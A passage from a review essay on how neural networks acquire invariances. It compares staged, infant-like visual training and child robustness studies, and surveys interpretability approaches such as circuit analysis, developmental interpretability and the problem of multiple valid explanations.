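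Lee and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded what a simulated agent saw as it moved randomly. They trained 18-layer ResNets without labels, each on 10,000 images of one object from one range of viewpoints. The most successful methods, SimCLR and BYOL, make two altered copies of an image by cropping, flipping and recolouring it, then train the network to represent both copies similarly. SimCLR also pushes the representations of different images apart.

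A network can't walk towards an object, so Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its activations to tell the two objects apart. Even when the classifier learned from only one range of viewpoints per object, SimCLR and BYOL did about as well as the chicks on the other 11 ranges. A network trained on ImageNet beat the chicks by 4.9 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks need no more data than newborn animals. They estimate that a chick takes in ten images a second, or 864,000 in its first day, far more than the 10,000 images given to each network. But each network went through its images 500 times, with new random alterations each time, for a total of 5 million presentations. They acknowledge that this increases the effective amount of data, but reply that a moving animal also collects many varied views. A more serious difference is that the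 classifier received labelled images of both objects, whereas the chicks had seen only one object before the test.

Each pair of copies came from a single image, so the networks did not use timing. The study therefore shows that views of one object can be enough to learn features that work from new angles, but it does not test the idea behind the trace rule.

### Simulating an infant's eyesight

Two studies imitate the way human vision improves with age. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and degraded its training images to match. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) simulated the first year of life and used video.

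| | Lu and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Photographs, mostly with labels | Video frames without labels |
| Acuity | Blur decreases smoothly | Blur decreases in five stages |
| Contrast | Faint components appear gradually | Not staged |
| Colour | Grey changes smoothly to full colour | Saturation rises in five stages, from 20–36% to 84–100% |
| Motion | None | Neighbouring frames paired throughout |

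Lu and colleagues simulate an acuity of 20/600 by blurring a 100-pixel image with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. Someone with that acuity has to stand 20 feet away to see what a typical adult sees from 600 feet. For 20/60, the standard deviation is 0.4 pixels. They simulate poor contrast sensitivity by splitting each image into waves and deleting those whose power is below a threshold. In one version, the threshold is about a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power at birth and falls to zero by adulthood. The strong waves mostly carry an object's overall structure, and many of the faint ones carry texture.

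They then measured shape bias with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a network gives the shape's label 50 times, the texture's label 10 times and some other label 40 times, its shape bias is 50/60, or 0.83. A high score means that the network's decisions are fairly invariant to texture, but the score excludes answers that match neither, like the 40 in this example.

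After ordinary training on 1.5 million photographs, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. The mildest staged training raised its shape bias to 0.70 and its accuracy to 65.0 per cent. A stronger version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the strongest reached a shape bias of 0.90, which is within the human range.

Contrast was responsible for most of the change, although earlier studies had concentrated on blur. Staging contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for acuity alone and 0.85 for all three factors together. Lu and colleagues trained only one network for each combination, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

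A network with a high shape bias may still recognize shapes poorly. An earlier method, which trains on photographs repainted in other styles, also produces a high shape bias, but a network trained this way recognized only 14 per cent of abstract shapes hidden in scenes. Lu and colleagues' strongest version recognized 36 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50 and between 12 and 21 per cent for three large vision-language models that are now outdated. The comparison with the vision-language models is less convincing because, although Lu and colleagues say they explicitly prompted these models to find the shape, the prompt they print only asks for one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Naming the scene would be a reasonable answer to that prompt.

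Cai and colleagues' results for shape are mixed. Their main method uses the infant stages for the first 30 per cent of training and ordinary augmentation for the rest. After training on video from a camera worn by a small child, one SimCLR network had a slightly higher shape bias than its conventionally trained counterpart (45 against 41 per cent) but recognized fewer silhouettes (41 against 54 per cent). A vision transformer trained with another method, DINO, had the same shape bias as its counterpart and recognized more silhouettes (62 against 51 per cent). These tests covered only three categories of object.

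### Does the order matter, or only the content?

Staged training shows a network many degraded images, which could help regardless of their order. Lu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the simulated ages. In three training runs of each kind, the networks trained in chronological order had a consistently higher shape bias than the shuffled ones after the first 20 simulated months. Lu and colleagues reported this control for shape bias but not for robustness.

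Cai and colleagues ran more controls. The table shows how their colour stages affected a SimCLR network's errors on corrupted images. The network learned from videos circling objects. A score of 100 equals AlexNet's error, and lower is better.

| Colour during training | Corruption error |
|---|---|
| Grey to colour | 84.8 |
| Same images, shuffled | 87.3 |
| Full colour throughout | 90.8 |
| Colour to grey | 94.1 |

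Shuffled images account for 3.5 points of the 6-point improvement over full colour, and the right order adds the other 2.5, so content mattered slightly more than order here. Order seemed to matter much more with the child's video and the full method. The error was 77.1 with the stages in order, 86.4 with the stages shuffled and 85.7 with standard training.

The effect of order is hard to judge in the staged SimCLR training because Cai and colleagues also lowered the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 as the images became clearer. Temperature controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar pairs of different images, so the benefit may depend partly on matching the two schedules. DINO showed the same general pattern with fixed temperatures, which suggests that temperature isn't the whole explanation.

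But shuffling the stages sometimes made DINO fail. On 50 categories, a DINO vision transformer reached an accuracy of 80.2 per cent with the stages in order, 16.8 per cent with them shuffled and 80.4 per cent with standard training. Training with the stages in order was thus no better than standard training on clean images, but it gave a lower corruption error, 67.8 against 72.2.

Compared with standard training, training in stages usually lowered error on corrupted images, but it sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images too. Cai and colleagues argue that the lower error on corrupted images suggests less reliance on shortcuts. However, standard training lacked both the stages and the pairing of neighbouring frames, so these comparisons can't separate their effects.

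The pairing had a clear effect of its own, but smooth motion was not the reason. Neighbouring frames in the object videos were already about 36 degrees apart, and doubling the gap barely changed the results. Replacing the other frames with artificially warped copies of a single frame raised the corruption error from 58.4 to 73.0. The network needed both different views and the information that they showed the same object. Chicks may also need smooth motion. Wood and Wood (2018), cited by Cai and colleagues, concluded that invariant recognition requires experience with objects that change smoothly over time.

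Both groups also cite children born with cataracts. After surgery, these children begin to see with sharper vision than a newborn's, and they can have lasting difficulty perceiving how facial features are arranged. This fits the idea that early blur is useful, but the difficulty could also come from the lack of normal vision before surgery.

Lu and colleagues suggest why development might favour a fixed order even if mixed training worked nearly as well. A child has to use its vision while still learning, and poor eyesight does less harm in infancy, when parents provide care, than at random moments throughout life. This argument gives no reason to expect that order matters for a network that nobody uses until training ends.

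### Children and networks trained on billions of images

*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) compared how well 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults recognized distorted images. If people recognize such images well only because they have seen so many images, young children should be much less robust than adults. Participants saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, then pointed to one of 16 categories. The pictures had black and white speckles, a smearing distortion, or conflicting shape and texture.

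Children aged 4 to 6 made more mistakes than adults even on undistorted pictures, mainly in certain categories. For example, they recognized 36 per cent of clocks, while adults recognized 97 per cent. But distortion reduced the children's accuracy by nearly the same proportion as the adults', and the children did better on distorted pictures than two networks trained on ImageNet. Shape bias was between 0.88 and 0.97 in every age group.

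Networks trained on between 14 million and 3.6 billion images were about as robust as people, and sometimes more so, but they had a weaker shape bias than people and made mistakes on different pictures. For speckled pictures, the agreement in errors was 0.36 between people of different ages and 0.13 between people and networks, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

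Huber and colleagues also estimated that 13- to 15-year-olds have seen about 779 million images, if every eye fixation counts as a new image. The network with similar robustness processed 7.2 billion during training, roughly ten times as many. The ratio depends on what counts as an image. The test also favoured people slightly, because it used only photographs that at least two adults had recognized in earlier experiments.

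Given these results, the amount of experience alone is unlikely to explain human robustness. Huber and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including better data, built-in assumptions about the world, and the replay of memories during sleep. They could not test the effect of early vision because the youngest children in their study were four. Lu and colleagues' experiments support the idea that better data helps, since changing how a network saw the same photographs brought its shape bias close to that of children.

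### Robustness and the units behind it

Staged training also made Lu and colleagues' networks more robust. On images with severe noise, blur or bad weather, their accuracy was about twice that of an ordinary ResNet-50. Some of this gain is unsurprising, since the networks had trained on heavily blurred images. Accuracy on adversarial images also rose, from 11 to 39 per cent for one standard attack, but this tested only very small changes to the images. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.001, which is about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

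Neither study of staged vision measured whether single units had become invariant, and a network can label distorted images correctly without invariant units. Lu and colleagues came closest with a two-dimensional plot of activations in a late layer. Pictures clustered by hidden shape in the networks with staged training and by scene in the other networks. This suggests that the representation in the staged networks is less sensitive to the scene, but it doesn't show which units became less sensitive or how.

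Cai and colleagues tracked how sensitive a network's output was to small changes in its weights during training. This sensitivity peaked around the fifth epoch and then declined, much as the density of synapses in a macaque's visual cortex rises and falls. When the training stages were shuffled, it only declined. A single number for a whole network isn't enough to establish that the two processes are alike. They also report that the network trained on the stages in order behaved like an infant at a visual cliff, an apparent drop beneath a sheet of glass. The test was one yes-or-no question about each of three rendered scenes, so guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

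The trace rule is much more specific about mechanism, because it states which weights should change and when. The neurons Li and DiCarlo recorded changed in the direction it predicts, although recordings of activity don't reveal which connections changed. Lu and colleagues argue that staged vision produces a shape bias because early images contain little texture, so a network has to rely on outlines and continues to do so once texture appears. The timing fits, since shape bias was already high at 20 simulated months and then stayed fairly stable. But the network could show the same bias whether it never developed strong texture detectors or developed them and gave them little weight in its decisions. Lu and colleagues saved checkpoints every five epochs, so someone could find out which happened by tracing the weights through training, which is the kind of work that developmental interpretability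 involves.

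## What would it take to understand how a network builds an invariance?

Even a complete record of how a network's weights changed during training wouldn't explain an invariance, because someone would still have to decide what to look for in it. Researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation. Some want a circuit that survives testing, some want to know how the circuit formed, and some want a mathematical theory that predicts it. Others think the training recipe explains more than the weights do. These differences matter even for a single unit, such as the one in InceptionV1 that responds to dog heads facing either way.

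### A circuit that passes tests

Olah and colleagues want claims about a network to be falsifiable, like claims about an organism in biology. They gave seven arguments that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves, and they recommend the same arguments for testing other features. The last column of the table applies each argument to the dog-head unit.

| Argument | Finding for curve detectors | What it would require for the dog-head unit |
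|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images optimized to excite a detector contain curves. | Optimized images contain dog heads. |
| Dataset examples | The photographs that excite a detector most contain curves in its orientation. Imperfect or tilted curves excite it less. | The photographs that excite the unit most show dog heads facing either way. |
| Synthetic examples | Detectors respond to drawn curves near their own orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. | The unit responds to computer-generated dog heads from many angles. |
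| Joint tuning | As a curve rotates, one detector's activation falls and the next one's rises. | Flipping a photograph swaps the activations of the left and right detectors and barely changes the unit's. |
| Implementation | The weights into a detector amount to a method for finding curves. | The weights combine a left and a right pathway that inhibit each other. |
| Use | Later units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from the detectors. | Later units for dogs take input from the unit. |
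| Hand-written weights | Weights set by hand largely reproduce the detectors' responses. | Two hand-built pathways reproduce the unit's responses. |

For the dog-head unit, Olah and colleagues looked at optimized images and photographs, traced the weights, and suggested using a 3D model to generate dog heads. They found that testing such complex features with images takes much more effort, while arguing from the weights remains fairly easy.

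The seven arguments compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, an optimized image shows that curves cause the response, but a search through photographs might reveal a second cause that the image may miss. Even together, the arguments don't rule out a rare second cause. The curve detectors also have many small weights whose purpose Olah and colleagues don't know.

Writing the weights by hand is the most demanding of the seven. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small network from scratch using the ideas they had found in InceptionV1. Its curve detectors responded much like the originals to curves of many sizes and orientations. This shows that those ideas are enough to produce roughly the right behaviour, but the original units may also use something else.

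Someone who understands a circuit should also be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In the toy dog-head detector, the invariant unit sums two pathways, L = ReLU(l − r) and R = ReLU(r − l). The table shows the predicted effect of three edits.

| Edit | Evidence (5, 1) | Evidence (1, 5) | Evidence (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cut the connection from L to the invariant unit | 0 | 4 | 0 |
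| Double the connection from L | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Remove the inhibition between the pathways | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The last edit turns the unit into a jumble detector. In InceptionV1, cutting the left pathway would show how much the unit depends on that pathway rather than on the more direct connections from units that detect parts of heads.

Predictions for the real network would be less exact. Many of the weights that Olah and colleagues display combine two successive convolutions and ignore the ReLU between them. Each claim also concerns only a few units. Olah and colleagues hope that researchers can eventually break claims about a whole network into claims about circuits. The accuracy guarantees for card-shuffling networks come closer to that goal, but only for a very small task.

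### The recipe instead of the weights

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording (2019) take nearly the opposite view. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They conclude that the code is a much better route to understanding than the trained network's connections or the responses of its units. They suspect the same is true of brains, whose rules for development and learning may be far simpler than what those rules produce, and recommend that neuroscientists pay more attention to the rules.

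On this view, an explanation of the dog-head unit would cover the architecture (a convolutional network), the objective (telling ImageNet's classes apart), the data (photographs of dogs facing both ways) and the learning rule (gradient descent). It would also show which of these the invariance depends on. To test whether it depends on the data, for example, researchers could train the network only on left-facing dogs and see whether the unit still responds to right-facing ones.

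An explanation of this kind applies to every network trained with the same recipe, whereas a traced circuit may exist in only one of them. But even a short recipe can involve very complex data, such as the more than a million photographs in ImageNet. We also can't tell from the recipe which mechanism a network will learn. Chughtai and colleagues' card-shuffling networks often used different representations when only their random initial weights differed. Likewise, someone who knew only InceptionV1's recipe couldn't tell whether the network would learn a union over cases or a jumble detector.

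### How the circuit formed

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposes to explain a trained network through the changes that produced it, much as developmental biology explains an organism. It hypothesizes that much of a network's structure emerges in phase transitions, abrupt reorganizations during training. Understanding these one at a time should be easier than understanding the finished network all at once. For the dog-head unit, a researcher would have to find out when it became invariant, which weights changed at that point, and which detectors already existed.

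The proposal relies on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. The theory measures the complexity of a solution by its learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the permitted loss, ε, decreases. The two-weight models from the discussion of symmetric losses are simple examples. The loss (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)² is below ε inside a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. The loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² is below ε in a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. The strip counts as simpler because its weights can be set less precisely.

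With n training examples, an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data, prefers the kind of solution with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ log n

Suppose a jumble detector has a loss of 0.1 and λ = 1, while a union over cases has a loss of 0 and λ = 10. With 100 examples, the values are 14.6 for the jumble and 46.1 for the union, so the learner selects the jumble. With 1,000 examples, they are 106.9 and 69.1, so it selects the union. The switch happens at about 570 examples, although neither solution has changed. This invented example shows how a small increase in data can abruptly replace one mechanism with another.

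This formula describes an ideal learner receiving more data, whereas gradient descent adjusts one set of weights step by step. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that most of the abrupt changes seen in training are nevertheless phase transitions in the theory's sense. In a review of their proposal, Vanessa Kosoy calls the missing link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent a major gap. She also thinks the theory should focus on why networks generalize, whether or not phase transitions are involved.

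There is some evidence that the learning coefficient tracks real changes. In *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues used it to divide a transformer language model's training into distinct stages, which they linked to changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

Hoogland and colleagues also list ways in which their programme could fail. Most structure might form gradually, or phase transitions might be too frequent to sort through. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the resulting structures might not add up to an understanding of the whole. The modular addition network gives reason to take the first possibility seriously, because its circuit had been forming gradually for thousands of epochs before its accuracy suddenly jumped. Researchers may also need several checkpoints from the first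 epoch to see how an invariance arises, since in Quiroga and colleagues' networks it settled within one or two epochs.

### Two lessons from earlier training

*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also argues that researchers should ask why a model developed a behaviour, not only how the finished model produces it. Two of its examples show what studying training can add.

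One concerns induction heads, which are parts of a transformer's attention layers. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. If "Marie Curie" has already appeared in a text, it helps the model continue a later "Marie" with "Curie". Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that these heads form abruptly early in training, at the same time as models get better at in-context learning, the ability to use examples and other information in the prompt. Later studies supported the link, but also found that in-context learning can disappear again during training and that models depend less on induction heads as they memorize individual tasks in their weights.

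The other example is class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one class of image. Leavitt and Morcos (2021) found that this selectivity harmed performance, even though the neurons had seemed promising for interpreting networks because their meaning seemed so clear. Ranadive and colleagues (2023) found that the selectivity was left over from early training. The dog-head unit responds to many breeds, so it isn't selective for a single class, but its clear response doesn't prove that it is useful either. To find out, a researcher would have to remove it at several checkpoints and measure the effect each time.

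Two things appearing together during training is only a correlation. Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for causation in language models that suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax. They changed when this representation appeared and confirmed that it led to a later improvement in grammar. The equivalent test for the dog-head unit would be to delay the left and right detectors and see whether the invariance also appears late.

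Biderman and colleagues suggest judging progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before: predicting a property before training ends, redirecting training while it is under way, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the desired property. They consider these abilities necessary for understanding but not sufficient, since someone could find such a procedure by trial and error without knowing why it works.

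Researchers have begun to work on the design problem. *Structural Inference* (2025) borrows a method from physics, where physicists learn about a material's structure by applying a small force and measuring the response. In a network, the force is a small change in the mixture of training data, and the response, called a susceptibility, is the change in the loss associated with one component. If slightly increasing the share of left-facing dogs affected some channels much more than others, those channels would be candidates for the left pathway. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the calculation to find a change in the data that should produce a chosen change in the network's structure. It reports predictable results in several settings.

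Biderman and colleagues also caution against describing a mechanism in too much detail. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that the general mechanisms of language models were consistent across checkpoints and model sizes, while the units involved changed considerably. An explanation of the dog-head unit should therefore distinguish the parts of the mechanism that would recur in another network from those specific to InceptionV1. Comparing the network with an untrained one also helps, because saliency maps and sparse autoencoders can give plausible-looking interpretations even of random weights.

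### A theory that predicts quantities

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory closer to physics. They point out that a network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight and activation. Networks are therefore hard to understand because they are complex, not because information is missing. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they start from the recipe, but they want equations that connect it to the results.

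They call this theory "learning mechanics" and give five kinds of evidence that it is emerging:

- simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, such as deep linear networks
- limits that make the mathematics easier, such as infinite width
- simple empirical laws, such as those relating loss to model size and data
- methods for separating the effects of settings such as the learning rate from the rest of training
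- behaviours that recur across many architectures and tasks.

They want the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. They use "comprehensive" to mean that one theory should cover the training process, the hidden representations and the final weights, and "humble" to mean that it should specify where it stops working.

Such a theory mostly concerns averages over many weights or units, so it would not predict which channel will become the dog-head unit. It might predict how many examples a network needs before its later layers become invariant to the direction a head faces, and how this number changes with the number of breeds. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula, n × mᴸ, makes this kind of prediction for interchangeable parts in artificial data. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of circuits to biology,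 and they expect the two to support each other.

### When many explanations fit

All of this is harder if more than one explanation fits the evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example was a network that computed exclusive or, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output.

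They tried two common strategies. One is to find a circuit that gives the right answers by itself, then assign each of its units a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agrees with the unit's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for activations that correspond to its intermediate steps. To test a match, the researcher gives an intermediate step the value it would have for a different input, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, at least one for each.

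In terms of dog heads, the two algorithms are "left without right, or right without left" and "left or right, but not both". The first is a union over cases. A network can contain both. Let l and r be 0 or 1, and suppose there are four hidden units:

ReLU(l − r), ReLU(r − l), ReLU(l + r) and ReLU(l + r − 1)

Their output weights are 1, 1, 1 and −2, and the network detects a head if the total is above ½. The first two units together are enough to give the right answer, and so are the last two. Removing either pair therefore changes no answers, and a researcher who removed only one pair might wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

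Here one could say that the network uses both methods. The ambiguity is worse when it concerns the same activations. Suppose two units output l − r and r − l without a ReLU. The first unit's activation is 1 when only a left-facing head is present, −1 when only a right-facing head is present, and 0 otherwise. If only 1 counts as "on", the unit detects a left-facing head without a right-facing one. If 0 also counts as "on", the unit is off only when a right-facing head appears without a left-facing one, so it detects the absence of that case. Interpreting the other unit in the same two ways gives two complete explanations of the network, one in which it reports a head when either unit is on and one in which it reports a head when either unit is off.

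The problem grew with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the activations, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

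The counts include cases where the same algorithm is assigned to different units, so there are fewer distinct algorithms than the counts suggest. Training a network on several logic gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for image classifiers, which have to distinguish many classes. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits.

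Méloux and colleagues discuss several possible responses:

- Accept multiple explanations, as long as they are good enough to predict or control the network.
- Adopt stricter criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, so they suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out.
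- Require several kinds of evidence, as Vilas and colleagues (2024) propose on the basis of lessons from cognitive neuroscience.
- Accept that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

How much evidence an explanation needs depends on the goal. Someone who only wants to stop a network from recognizing left-facing heads can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effect of an edit. But showing that the network builds its invariance as a union over cases requires evidence against the alternative explanations.

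Better inputs can sometimes provide that evidence. With l = r = ½, the first two units in the four-unit example give a total of 0, while the last two give 1. The two algorithms give the same output on every all-or-nothing input but different outputs on partial evidence, which is common in photographs. Better inputs wouldn't help us choose between the two readings of the units without ReLU, since the activations are the same under both.

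### Do two networks share an explanation?

Researchers may be able to compare the mechanisms of two networks without first explaining either. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To approximate this, they make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect how it performs the task. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's.

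Their algorithm repeatedly asks whether network A is closer to a variant of itself than to network B, and whether B is closer to a variant of itself than to A. Each "yes" scores 1. If s is the average total per round, then

congruity = 1 − |s − 1|

If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 2 and the congruity is 0. If the other network is closer half the time, s is 1 and the congruity is 1, so the activations provide no evidence that the networks work differently.

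Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so congruity also reflected how closely related two solutions were.

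They then compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

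The method doesn't entirely avoid the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. To make the variants for this test, Sun and Toneva needed to know which components were outside the circuit, and they relied on circuits that other researchers had identified. If several circuits fit equally well, the choice among them could affect the result. Still, the method could help show whether other image classifiers use the same mechanism as the dog-head circuit, which remains an open question.

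### A study that would meet all four standards

A small convolutional network that learns to recognize animals would be a good subject for such a study, with invariance to the direction of the head as the target. A mirror flip is exact and easy to undo, and researchers can control how often each species faces left or right in the training photographs. The study could have five steps:

1. **Predict.** Before training, use a theory to calculate how normalized variance under flips should depend on the number of photographs and on the number of species shown facing both ways.
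2. **Vary the recipe.** Train about thirty networks for each condition, changing one ingredient at a time, and save several checkpoints from the first epoch. Test each network on species that it has seen facing only one way.
3. **Verify the circuit.** Trace the weights into the invariant units, apply the seven arguments, and predict the effects of edits. Do the same for rival explanations, including a jumble detector, and use images with partial evidence for both directions to tell them apart. Report every explanation that survives.
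4. **Trace its formation.** Find out whether the left and right detectors appeared before the invariant units. Then withhold right-facing heads for part of training and check whether the invariance is delayed as predicted.
5. **Design it.** Choose training data that should produce a union over cases in some new networks and a jumble detector in others, then check the circuits that form.

Researchers have done versions of most of these steps, but largely for other tasks:

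| Step | Closest existing work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Cagnetta and colleagues' formula for artificial data | The poses of objects in photographs |
| Vary the recipe | Zaidi and colleagues' experiments with transformed categories | The circuits behind the invariance |
| Verify the circuit | Olah and colleagues' dog-head circuit and Cammarata and colleagues' hand-built curve detectors | Weight edits and a hand-built circuit for heads |
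| Compare rival explanations | Méloux and colleagues' exhaustive search and Sun and Toneva's congruity | Pose invariance in image classifiers |
| Trace its formation | Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network and Wang and colleagues' stages of training | The formation of a pose-invariant unit |
| Design it | *Patterning* | A choice between two ways of becoming invariant |

The hardest part is probably the initial prediction, because no existing theory describes the poses of real objects well enough to supply the numbers. Editing the weights of the dog-head circuit should be much easier. The circuit is already mapped, and the union over cases predicts that cutting the left pathway would greatly weaken the response to left-facing heads and leave the response to right-facing heads almost unchanged.
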